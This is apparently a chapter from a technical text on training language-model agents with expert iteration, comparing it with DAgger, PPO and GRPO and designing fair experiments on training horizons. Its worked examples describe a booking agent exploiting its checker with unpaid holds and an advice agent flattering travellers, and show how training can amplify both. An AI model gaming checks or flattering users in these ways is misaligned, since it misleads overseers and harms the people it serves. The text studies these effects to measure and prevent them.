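Aviary, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is an early example of the whole procedure. Narayanan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model even by 2024 standards, separately on two kinds of task.

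The first was molecular cloning, in which biologists cut and join pieces of DNA. The agent answered multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called SeqQA, using tools that could search for DNA sequences, simulate cutting them with an enzyme, or design the short strands needed to copy them. It had at most ten steps. Part of the difficulty was that positions in a sequence started at one in the questions but at zero in the tools, so the agent had to learn to convert between the two.

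The untrained model solved 1% of these tasks, too few to start the loop. Narayanan and colleagues therefore collected 2,841 successful rollouts from a larger model and trained the small one to imitate them, which produced a large initial improvement. Eight rounds of expert iteration then added 14 percentage points. The agent did better on the training tasks than on the test tasks, which the researchers took as a sign of some overfitting. There were only 500 training questions, and the model was trained on many rollouts of each.

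The second kind of task was LitQA2, a set of questions that each require finding a specific passage in the scientific literature. The agent could search a collection of papers, gather evidence and propose an answer, in up to 18 steps. Before training, the model scored 30%, and training on 430 demonstrations improved it significantly. Expert iteration, with extra attempts at the harder questions, then raised the score slightly, to 72% on the test set. That set has 49 questions, each worth about two percentage points, so a small gain is hard to distinguish from chance.

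On both tasks, most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. On SeqQA, majority voting then added about 20 points, more than the eight rounds of training had. Majority voting runs the trained agent many times and takes its most common answer, so this gain shows that the agent could still reach many correct answers that it often missed on a single attempt.

### How failures appear in the logs

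The Aviary agent also came to use a narrower range of tool sequences on SeqQA than the demonstrations did, and its rollouts were generally shorter. This may only mean that the agent found a more direct method, but it becomes a problem when the agent can no longer solve tasks that need a different approach.

To detect this, the developer can compare the single-attempt pass rate with the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in, say, 16 attempts. If the first rises while the second stalls or falls, training is making the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve. The larger masked model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows this pattern. During GRPO, its single-attempt score rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its score over 16 attempts fell from 24.7% to 23.6%, a change within the margin of error. Raising the temperature slightly did not restore the lost variety, as the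 model solved no additional tasks. Taking more rollouts on neglected tasks, or restarting from an earlier model, is more likely to help.

Overfitting shows up as a widening gap between the pass rates on training and held-out tasks. If the developer looks only at the training tasks, the run will seem to be going well.

Bad habits inside successful rollouts are harder to spot because both pass rates can look healthy for a while, so the developer has to count the habits directly. Pan and colleagues tracked how often an agent repeated the same action three times in a row. Before training, their 32-billion-parameter model did this on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. If the task is easy enough, an agent stuck like this sometimes passes anyway, and the filter then keeps the whole rollout.

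### When successful rollouts make the agent worse

Lauffer and colleagues, working at Scale AI, measured how much training on such rollouts can harm an agent. They fine-tuned software agents of 7 and 32 billion parameters using only the agents' own rollouts that had passed their tests. The smaller model improved little, if at all, and the larger one became much worse.

In *on-policy expert corrections*, the student model starts the task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns a stronger model takes over and finishes it. The developers keep the rollout if the final code passes its tests, then train the student only on the stronger model's turns. This shows the student how to continue from situations it got itself into, including bad ones. In one rollout, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the stronger model found and fixed it.

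They also removed any rollout that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This excluded 8.5% of the smaller model's rollouts and 3.6% of the larger model's. The scores below show the effect of omitting each precaution.

| Student | Before training | Full method | No repetition filter | Training on the student's turns too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
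| 7B, SWE-bench Lite | 13.3% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 31.2% | 40% | 36.4% | 31.8% |

Without the repetition filter, the smaller model ended up worse than before training. Lauffer and colleagues explain that a looping rollout contains a long run of nearly identical actions, so it has an outsized effect on training. This is plausible, but their analysis of failures doesn't clearly support it for the larger model. GPT-5, which they used to classify the unsolved tasks, labeled about 7% of the failures as loops after training without the filter and about 10% after training with it. The repetitive rollouts may have harmed the model in some other way.

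The 32B training data also included ordinary demonstrations, which produced part of the larger gain. A mixture of 961 corrected rollouts and 961 demonstrations scored 39.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 demonstrations alone, which is fairly good evidence that the corrections help.

Expert iteration may still work on other agent tasks despite the poor results from the students' own rollouts. Both students had already trained on thousands of demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their own rollouts may have been worse than those demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also found that self-training didn't help a general-purpose software agent, but it did help when a fixed workflow guided the model through each stage. Aviary's rollouts were also short. Self-training seems riskier when the agent has many turns and few constraints, though these experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the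 cause.

### DAgger for language-model agents

On-policy expert corrections adapt DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. DAgger addresses *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts alone. A booking agent trained on perfect demonstrations has never seen a basket containing a flight for the wrong month, so if it makes that mistake, it has no example of how to recover. In the worst case, imitation errors grow with the square of the number of steps.

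DAgger lets the student act, asks a teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and trains the student on those answers. Under the theory's assumptions, errors then grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the method is awkward for language models because a teacher that supplies one action at a time never finishes the task, which leaves no result to test, and because asking the teacher at every step is expensive.

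*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The student trains on the teacher's preferred action for every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 11.2% to 27.3%, compared with 22.9% for fine-tuning on the teacher's successful rollouts. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 7.7% to 29.8%, compared with 23.4% for fine-tuning. A version in which the teacher takes over once and finishes the task, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method, reached 24.5% with the smaller model and 27.3% with the larger one.

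They also measured the distance between the smaller student's action probabilities and the teacher's in situations the student itself reached. With ordinary fine-tuning, this distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10, as the theory of covariate shift would predict.

The comparison with GRPO, which barely improved either model, is less informative because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods had more than 2,000. The breakdown of why agents failed to submit any code also rests on very few cases. The smaller trained models other than GRPO each failed to submit code on roughly seven to 13 tasks, so a single rollout can greatly change the percentage of those failures that involved loops.

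Both methods are good ways to make an agent more competent if a stronger model is available, but they are less suited to an experiment on feedback. In DAgger, the student copies the teacher's actions whether or not the rollout succeeds, so the reward plays no part in selecting the training data. To find out what a model learns from a particular reward, an experimenter should use the model's own rollouts and remove repetitive ones with simple rules, applied identically in every version of the experiment.

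### AutoFyn and the limits of the name

AutoFyn, from Hasan and colleagues, keeps the model's weights frozen and uses written notes instead of fine-tuning. Each round begins with a fresh session that reads files left by earlier rounds. A coordinating model assigns other copies of the model, or other models, to explore the problem and to plan and build possible solutions. A check outside the model scores the results, for instance by running an attack on a piece of software to see whether the attack succeeds. The system saves the best solution so far, along with lessons, failed approaches and next steps.

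AutoFyn resembles expert iteration in that a slow process of search and checking produces better work than a single attempt, and the results change how the model behaves in the next round. On the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, GLM 5.2 scored 32.0 out of 42 with AutoFyn and 20.7 with its maker's own coding agent. Claude Fable 5 scored full marks with both. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the two set-ups also differ in running time and tools, so the gain can't be credited to the loop alone.

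However, the network in the 2017 method learned from many positions and could then choose better moves in new ones without searching. AutoFyn's notes concern one goal, and the system searches again in every round. The closest equivalent would be a model that does better on its own when given the notes, but Hasan and colleagues report no test of this. Their rule for saving solutions ensures that the best score never falls, provided the scores are reliable and comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the model's behaviour improves.

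The notes can also record that an approach failed and why, so the formula for how a strategy's share grows doesn't apply to AutoFyn.

"Search with a persistent memory" would describe AutoFyn more accurately. This matters when studying what a model has learned, because deleting AutoFyn's files leaves the original model unchanged, while fine-tuning stores learned habits in the weights.

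## When to use expert iteration rather than a policy-gradient method

The main alternatives to expert iteration are PPO and GRPO, two policy-gradient methods. Like expert iteration, they sample rollouts and score them, but they learn from failed rollouts as well as successful ones. They also usually make only a few small updates before sampling again, whereas expert iteration may fine-tune on thousands of rollouts first.

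### How PPO and GRPO use a batch of rollouts

GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same task and gives each one an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the agent attempts the Lisbon booking eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO then makes every token the agent wrote in the two successes more likely and every token in the six failures less likely. Expert iteration would train only on the two successes. If all eight attempts fail, the agent learns nothing from the task under either method. If all eight pass, it learns nothing under GRPO, while expert iteration trains on all of them.

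PPO gets its baseline from a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the final reward from each point in a rollout. If the critic estimates a 50% chance of success on the search results page and 80% after the agent sorts the results by departure time, PPO can credit the sorting specifically. GRPO gives every action in the rollout the same advantage.

Policy-gradient methods that use clipping, such as PPO and GRPO, limit how far each batch can move the model. They compare a token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that produced the rollout, and stop pushing it further in the same direction once it has risen or fallen by more than a set amount, often 20%. Many versions also add a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Expert iteration doesn't include clipping or a KL penalty by default.

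### Memory, engineering and access

The memory savings that made RAFT attractive in 2023 matter less now. GRPO has no critic, and LOOP, a PPO variant from *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), keeps only one copy of the model in memory.

Policy-gradient training still takes more engineering than expert iteration. The system needs the probability of every sampled token under the policy that produced it, and it has to keep sending new weights to the machines that run the agent. Chen and colleagues used eight GPUs for rollouts and eight for training. They ended each batch once 90% of the rollouts had finished and every task had at least four finished rollouts, so that a few slow ones didn't hold up the rest.

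The training step in expert iteration is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a file of successful rollouts. A developer who can sample from a model and upload examples to a fine-tuning service can therefore run the whole loop without access to the weights, provided the service can exclude tool output from the loss. The developer can also read the file before training and count how many rollouts use a particular exploit.

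Expert iteration also works better with stale rollouts, meaning those generated by an earlier version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that it stayed stable on stale data that often made policy-gradient methods diverge. This helps when feedback comes late. If the developer can score a booking only after the trip, the rollout will be weeks old when it gets its reward, and it will be stale unless training paused in the meantime.

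### What the comparisons on mathematics found

The early results favoured expert iteration. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Havrilla, Du and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on school-level word problems from GSM8K. After supervised training on human-written solutions, the models solved 41% and 48% of the test problems. Two rounds of expert iteration raised these scores to 48% and 53%, while PPO with the same right-or-wrong reward reached 44% and 51%. Without the human-written solutions, the two methods scored about the same on GSM8K, but expert iteration did much better on SVAMP, another set of word problems (69% against 51% for the larger model).

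In Havrilla and colleagues' runs that began with supervised training, expert iteration used about ten times as many rollouts as PPO. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory requirements slowed it down. PPO was also harder to run. Without a KL penalty, it collapsed after about a hundred updates, and training the critic interfered with training the policy until the researchers separated the two.

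They caution that this result may not extend to other settings. The problems had reliable answers and involved no chance events, conditions that suit imitating successful attempts. They note that earlier studies found PPO did better when the reward came from a learned model of human preferences, perhaps because clipping and the KL penalty make it harder for the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

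In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap with newer models, this time slightly in GRPO's favour. They trained on mathematics problems from a collection of about 860,000, sampling four answers to each. Averaged over three tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with RAFT, 52.5% with PPO and 56.3% with GRPO. RAFT++, which adds clipping and a correction for stale samples, reached 56.1% while training only on correct answers. Most of RAFT's disadvantage therefore came from how it reused its samples, and very little from ignoring incorrect answers. With a small Llama model, RAFT++ scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

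RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choices, had fallen much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failed answers help keep the model exploring. When they loosened the clipping limit on probability increases, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved more in the later stages, which supports this explanation.

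Xiong and colleagues also found that training on failures can do harm. They used REINFORCE with no baseline and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Dropping the problems on which all four answers were wrong produced the largest gain in reward. On those problems, training makes all four answers less likely without a better one to make more likely. Xiong and colleagues think that GRPO beats plain REINFORCE mainly because it ignores such problems. Their results don't fully support this, because subtracting the average reward also cancels the effect of these problems, yet doing only that brought no improvement. The harm also depends on the choice of rewards, since a wrong answer worth 0 would have had no effect.

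### Expert iteration against policy gradients on an agent task

Chen and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison for agents. They used AppWorld, which simulates nine apps, including email, payments and shopping, that the agent operates by writing code. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 72 tasks, with six rollouts per task and up to 40 turns per rollout, and matched expert iteration's settings to those of the policy-gradient runs where they could. AppWorld's challenge test has harder tasks and includes apps that don't appear in training.

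| Method | Normal test | Challenge test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| One large round of filtering and fine-tuning | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Expert iteration, many small rounds | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.0% | 42.7% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

Expert iteration matched GRPO on the normal test but scored seven to ten points lower on the challenge test, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that expert iteration overfitted more. Many small rounds of expert iteration also did much better than one large round, so some of the benefit people attribute to policy gradients may come from sampling fresh data more often.

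LOOP compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others on the same task, doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation, and makes several updates per batch. Adding the division lowered its score on the normal test by nine points, probably because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

LOOP's lead over expert iteration is probably real, but the algorithms weren't the only difference. The policy-gradient methods gave a rollout partial credit for the share of a task's checks it passed, while expert iteration kept only rollouts that passed them all. LOOP could therefore learn from a rollout that passed five of six checks, which expert iteration discarded. The table also reports the best checkpoint for each method. LOOP averaged 66.4% and 41.7% over three training runs, but those repeated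 runs didn't include expert iteration.

### Why policy gradients can collapse on agent tasks

An agent trained with a policy-gradient method can improve for a while and then get worse quickly. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call one form of this the "echo trap". They used PPO and GRPO to train a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on three small games. Its reasoning was varied early in training, but later it repeated the same phrases whatever the situation, and its performance fell.

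Warning signs often appeared before rewards collapsed. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards under PPO dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Once the gradients began to spike, the run rarely recovered. Training only on the 50% of starting positions whose results varied most prevented the collapse in this game, and training on the top 75% delayed it from step 100 to step 140. This filtering helped GRPO less than PPO.

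These episodes had at most five turns, so collapse can happen even on short tasks. It doesn't always happen, though, and a 3-billion-parameter model improved without collapsing on WebShop, a simulated online shop. After LOOP training, Chen and colleagues' much larger agent completed one AppWorld task in 98 of 100 attempts, using a different sequence of calls in 94 of them.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, explain why longer tasks are especially hard for GRPO. Suppose the booking agent passes 50% of the time overall, but 90% of the time once it has found the right flight. GRPO still uses 0.5 as the baseline on the payment page, where 0.9 would be right. Before the division by the standard deviation, actions on that page get an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.1 in a successful rollout, which is too much credit, and −0.5 instead of −0.9 in a failed one, which is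 too little blame. If $b$ is the baseline in use, $b^*$ is the best baseline for that situation and $g$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability, the extra variance in the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

In an experiment with a search tool, this mismatch grew as the agent got more turns. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.5% with PPO and 39.5% with GRPO across seven sets of questions, but GRPO's result varied more than twice as much between training runs. PPO was slower because its critic needed time to become useful.

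Jiang and colleagues' own method, HPO, reached about 44%. It compares the agent's actions with those in successful rollouts, using a language-embedding model to match actions that mean roughly the same thing. In one version, the successful rollouts are a fixed set from the starting model, the same data a first round of expert iteration would use. This version can still learn when every new attempt fails. They compare HPO with other policy-gradient methods but not with expert iteration, so the gain from fine-tuning alone on those rollouts is unknown.

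The evidence on critics is mixed. PPO did worse than GRPO on AppWorld, where Chen and colleagues attached a small critic to the policy to save memory and found that it predicted rewards poorly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO stayed stable longer than GRPO on two games, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where chance makes outcomes hard to predict. A critic seems to be worth using only if it can learn to tell promising situations from bad ones.

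### Which findings should carry over

Both methods should usually shift common strategies in the same direction. In the earlier example, the agent places an unpaid hold in 10% of its rollouts, and those rollouts always pass. Honest booking passes 60% of the time, so the overall pass rate is 64%. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.36 for the hold and −0.04 for honest booking, so GRPO also moves the agent towards the exploit. This agrees with the derivation showing that the first step of expert iteration follows the policy gradient.

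This holds only if the two methods reward the same thing. A filter that keeps only the largest savings selects for gambles, while a policy gradient on average savings may not. The speed of the shift doesn't carry over, because it depends on the learning rate, the clipping and the number of updates.

Rare behaviours are less predictable. If expert iteration fits its data perfectly, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor however rare it is, provided it appears in the rollouts. A policy gradient behaves differently. In the simplest model, where the policy has one adjustable score for each of two strategies, a small step changes the log-odds of B against A by an amount proportional to

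$$p_A\,p_B\,(Q_B-Q_A)$$

where $p$ is a strategy's share of rollouts and $Q$ its pass rate. With the same pass rates, the log-odds of an exploit with a 0.1% share grow about 90 times more slowly than those of one with a 10% share. A language model is far more complicated than this, and real expert iteration doesn't fit its data perfectly, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A policy-gradient run may also collect far more rollouts in total, giving a rare exploit more chances to appear.

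Training can also remove rare behaviours. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their developers' fully trained versions on agent tasks. The trained version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model solved 26% of WebShop tasks in all 128 attempts, up from 0% for the base model, but the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44%. Policy gradients may not be the cause, because the developers haven't fully disclosed their training recipes, and Oh and colleagues gave the base models a more forgiving set-up for calling tools. In Havrilla and colleagues' much shorter runs with a right-or-wrong reward, neither expert iteration nor PPO reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 96 attempts.

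Findings about failures are the least likely to transfer between the two methods. If the checker catches half of the agent's unpaid holds, expert iteration discards those rollouts, while GRPO makes their actions less likely, provided other attempts at the same task score better. GRPO may therefore suppress a partly detectable exploit faster. But it also penalises the sound steps in failed rollouts, and most steps were sound in the sample of failed rollouts checked for *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*.

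Expert iteration often stops after a few rounds, so it also provides little evidence about very long training. Performance in Havrilla and colleagues' runs levelled off after two to five rounds, whereas the change of leader in Xiong and colleagues' experiment and the collapses in Wang and colleagues' came after dozens or hundreds of updates. If an exploit starts at 10% and grows in every round of expert iteration, a developer should expect GRPO to strengthen it too, but seeing no exploit in three rounds is only weak evidence that a thousand GRPO updates would be safe. A developer with access to the weights can check by running GRPO from the same starting model, with the same tasks and rewards, and counting the same behaviours throughout.

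## Designing a fair comparison of short and long horizons

An experimenter can study how a longer horizon affects what a model learns by training copies of the model with different horizons and comparing their behaviour. This comparison is difficult because "horizon" has three meanings, which tend to change together in ordinary expert iteration. Changing the horizon also changes how much training data each copy gets, so a difference in behaviour may come from the amount of data.

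### Three meanings of "horizon"

The *episode horizon* is the most steps the agent may take in one attempt. The *feedback horizon* is how long after an action its consequences still count towards the score. The *optimisation horizon* is how many steps back a reward can strengthen an action.

For the booking agent, the episode horizon might be ten clicks or thirty. The feedback horizon depends on whether the checker judges the booking at the confirmation page or after the traveller is home. The optimisation horizon determines whether a good trip reinforces only the final click on the payment button or also the search that began the booking.

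Raising an agent's step limit from ten to thirty has several effects, even if the developer changes no other setting. The agent can do more, its score arrives later and reflects more consequences, and a success reinforces up to thirty actions instead of ten. Any of these effects could explain a later change in the agent's behavior, so a clean experiment compares two or more versions of the training that differ in only one horizon.

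| Horizon | Short arm | Long arm | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | At most 10 steps | At most 30 steps | The checker, and when it checks |
| Feedback | Score the conversation after one turn | Score the same conversation after its consequences | The conversations, and the turns used for training |
| Optimisation | Keep single steps by their immediate score | Keep whole rollouts by their final score | Where the scores come from |

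The episode horizon is the easiest to change because it is a single setting. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) varied it for web agents, comparing limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The checker should examine every booking after the same delay, whatever the step limit, so that the feedback horizon stays the same.

To compare feedback horizons, the experimenter lets every conversation run to its outcome and scores both the first answer and the outcome. One arm keeps the conversations whose first answer passes, and the other keeps those whose outcome passes. Both arms should train on the same turns of the conversations they keep, because otherwise they would differ in the text they learn from as well as in the feedback.

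Changing the optimisation horizon requires a score for every step. With only a final score, an optimisation horizon of one step would train the agent on its last action and nothing before it. Suppose instead that a judge gives each step $t$ a score $r_t$ as the agent takes it. An optimisation horizon of $m$ steps then evaluates the action at step $t$ by

$$G_t=\sum_{j=t}^{t+m-1} r_j$$

With $m=1$, expert iteration selects individual steps by their own scores and trains on each with the preceding record as context. At the longest horizon, it keeps or discards whole rollouts. Reinforcement learning more often shortens the horizon by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward 20 steps later still counts for 12% of its value, whereas a five-step cut-off removes it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that when $m$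 is greater than one, rewards beyond the window still influence an action indirectly, because they shape later actions, which affect the rewards inside the window.

A fair comparison should change the horizon without changing the source of the feedback. The simplest experiment would change both, because it would compare steps kept by a judge's immediate score with rollouts kept by a program's check of the final result. Farquhar and colleagues gave both arms the same scores and changed only how many earlier steps each score could be credited to. The equivalent in expert iteration is to filter individual steps by their scores in one arm and whole rollouts by the sum of the same step scores in the other.

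None of these settings directly determines how far ahead the trained model plans. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the stretch of time that training pressures a model to optimise over the "incentivized episode". For a ten-click booking scored after the trip, the incentivized episode lasts weeks. Training can still produce a model whose goals extend beyond that period.

### How the timing of feedback can reverse the result

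Suppose a traveller asks the agent whether a forty-minute connection is a good idea. The agent can flatter the traveller by calling the choice clever, or warn that the connection is tight. Initially, it flatters in 20% of its answers.

If travellers rate the answers immediately, 90% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones pass. If they rate the same answers after the trip, 60% of candid answers still pass, but only 40% of flattering ones do, because some of the travellers missed their flight. By the strategy-share rule given earlier, each round of immediate scoring multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, while each round of later scoring multiplies them by two-thirds.

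| Rounds completed | Flattery, scored at once | Flattery, scored after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 6.9% |

Each arm improves on the measure used to train it. In the first arm, the pass rate on immediate ratings rises from 66% to 74%, but the pass rate after the trip would fall from 56% to 51%. In the second arm, the pass rate after the trip rises from 56% to 59%, but the pass rate on immediate ratings would fall from 66% to 62%. An experimenter who compared 74% with 59% would pick the wrong agent, so every arm needs to be scored on both measures.

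Later feedback doesn't always reverse the trend. If most travellers made their connection and flattery passed 65% of the time after the trip, flattery would still grow to 24% after three rounds, though more slowly than with the shorter horizon. The trend reverses only if bad consequences are common enough to bring flattery's pass rate below candour's.

### Why the arms get different amounts of data

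The main confound in these experiments is *yield*, the number of usable training examples per batch of rollouts. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of success over $n$ steps is $0.95^n$.

| Steps needed | Success rate | Rollouts for 1,000 successes | Steps sampled, if failures run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | about 1,300 | about 6,500 |
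| 20 | 36% | about 2,800 | about 56,000 |
| 50 | 8% | about 13,000 | about 650,000 |

Getting the same number of successes takes ten times as many rollouts at 50 steps as at five, and a hundred times as many steps in total. If both arms instead get 1,300 rollouts, the long arm trains on about 100 successes and the short arm on about 1,000. The long arm might then do poorly only because it had too little data.

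The gap also changes during training. At 99% success per step, the 50-step tasks would succeed 61% of the time and the five-step tasks 95%, so the gap in yield would shrink from tenfold to about 1.6-fold. Data matched in the first round therefore won't stay matched in later rounds.

Real agents depart from this calculation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also assumes constant, independent accuracy at first, but finds that models' accuracy varies over a long task and that they may correct their mistakes. *h1* (2025) chained school mathematics problems into longer tasks and found that success depended on more than accuracy on single problems. Chaining is a useful way to lengthen a task without changing its content much, but the experimenter should measure the yield instead of predicting it from single-step accuracy.

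A step limit can also push yield in the opposite direction. The table compares tasks that need different numbers of steps. If the tasks stay the same, a limit of five steps makes every task that needs six fail. Shen and colleagues note that their short limits produced significantly less training data because there were fewer successes and each was shorter. Raising the limit doesn't necessarily fix this in the first few rounds of training. According to *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents with up to 75 rounds of tool use, extra tool-use rounds early in training mostly prolong attempts that fail anyway. It therefore starts with a low limit and raises it as the agent improves. This is reasonable for training, but it makes a comparison harder to interpret because the horizon and the amount of training increase together.

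Feedback timing also affects the number of training examples. In the flattery example, 1,000 first-round conversations give 660 training examples when travellers rate them immediately and 560 when they rate them after the trip. The experimenter can make the sets equal in size by randomly discarding 100 examples from the larger one. Discarding the lowest-rated examples instead would make the filter stricter and change what it selects for.

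### What to match

An experimenter can equalise the short- and long-horizon arms in four ways, each suited to a different question. In the example with 95% success per step, 13,000 five-step rollouts would give about 10,000 successes, while 13,000 fifty-step rollouts would give about 1,000.

Comparing horizons with **equal rollouts** measures the horizon's whole effect, including its effect on yield, for a developer with a fixed number of attempts. Longer attempts use more computation, so a developer with a fixed budget should match the sampled steps or the computation instead.

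**Keeping equal numbers of examples** means that every arm trains on the same number of successes. But a thousand long successes contain 50,000 actions and a thousand short ones only 5,000, so the long arm still gets much more training. Its successes may also come from different tasks. Keeping the same number of successes from each task in every arm makes the task mix equal, but requires dropping tasks that one arm never passes.

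Matching **training tokens** means both arms train on the same amount of text, so it is easier to attribute a result to the content of the rollouts. However, the long arm then learns from fewer separate successes, so chance has more influence on what it learns. In this example, equal rollouts happen to give both arms about 50,000 training actions, but 13,000 attempts at the 20-step tasks would give about 93,000.

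With **equal final skill**, the experimenter compares checkpoints with the same pass rate on held-out tasks. This helps show whether agents behave differently for reasons other than competence. A more capable agent might exploit a checker less because it can do the work honestly, or more because it can find the exploit. However, matching on skill also removes any difference in behavior that the longer horizon causes by changing skill, and the two checkpoints will usually have had different amounts of training.

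The most informative main comparison for studying what feedback teaches uses the same number of examples per task and about the same number of tokens in both arms. Results with equal rollouts should appear beside it. Feedback timing is the easiest horizon to study this way because both arms can start from the same conversations.

### Why long rollouts are harder to learn from

Even with equal data, a long-horizon arm may learn more slowly because of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions caused a result. An agent may take a hundred turns and receive one score at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for this problem, notes that expert iteration chooses which rollouts to learn from but doesn't divide credit within them.

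The training objective gives equal weight to every token the agent wrote in a kept rollout, so training reinforces a useful click more than a pointless one only if the useful click appears more often in the rollouts that pass. That difference is hard to detect when each action has little effect on the outcome. Suppose the agent sorts by departure time in half its rollouts, and 52.5% of these pass, compared with 47.5% of the rest. On average, sorting will appear in 52.5% of the kept rollouts. With 100 kept rollouts, the standard error is five percentage points, so the 2.5-point increase is easily lost in sampling noise. The increase equals two standard errors only with about 1,600 kept rollouts. A single choice often matters less in a long task than in a short one, so the long-horizon arm may need more examples to learn it.

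Jiang and colleagues say that the variance in the final return after the same action can grow exponentially with the horizon. The variance of a pass/fail score can't grow like this because it never exceeds 0.25. The difficulty in expert iteration comes from small differences between actions and too few successes.

Long rollouts can be good evidence about individual steps. If a single mistake ruins the task, the filter keeps a 50-step rollout only when all 50 steps are correct, so few rollouts pass. When the agent can recover from mistakes, more rollouts pass, but some of them contain mistakes.

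To check whether a step helped, an experimenter can restore the website and the agent to their state before that step, try the recorded action and an alternative, and let the agent continue from each many times. Zhang shows that a fair comparison of this kind gives an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Records alone may not be enough to determine even whether the effect was positive, because something missing from them may have influenced both the action and the result. Restoring states takes considerable resources, but it could establish whether a habit that spread in the long-horizon arm was useful or had merely accompanied success.

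### A full protocol

A test of feedback timing might use one starting model and 400 requests for travel advice, with eight attempts at each request per round and three rounds. Three arms would choose which conversations to fine-tune on by the traveller's rating, one using the rating given after the first answer, one the rating at the end of the conversation, and one the rating after the trip. A fourth arm would choose conversations at random. Each arm should run five times with different random seeds, making 60 fine-tuning runs. Within each repeat, all four arms can share the first batch of conversations because they start from the same model, so the experiment needs 45 batches, or 144,000 conversations.

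Waiting for that many real trips is impractical, so a language model would have to play the traveller and simulate the outcome, in the same way for every arm. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for shopping and other advice. It compared immediate ratings with ratings made after the simulated user had seen some or all of the outcome, and measured how well the purchase served the user separately from the user's satisfaction. This kind of outcome measure shouldn't depend on what the agent claimed.

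The random arm shows what repeated sampling and fine-tuning do without useful feedback. It should keep as many conversations from each task as the other arms do. In theory it leaves the mix of strategies unchanged on average, but training on low-temperature samples can narrow the model's choices, and repeated fine-tuning can damage other skills. If flattery rose from 20% to 30% in the random arm, the immediate rating would probably explain only about 16 points of the 26-point rise in the first arm. A test of step limits needs a separate random arm for each limit, since random five-step rollouts differ from random 20-step ones.

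Experiments on mathematics show how much such a control can matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines a random reward as a coin toss that ignores both the question and the answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Some researchers attribute the Qwen gain to clipping, which expert iteration doesn't use by default, so the effect may be smaller there. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems, because it could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% in 54.6% of cases. Held-out tasks should therefore be newer than the model where possible.

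A control arm trained with random rewards on another model can't replace one trained on the model being studied. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards in 16 paired runs, and the outcomes still differed between the checkpoints.

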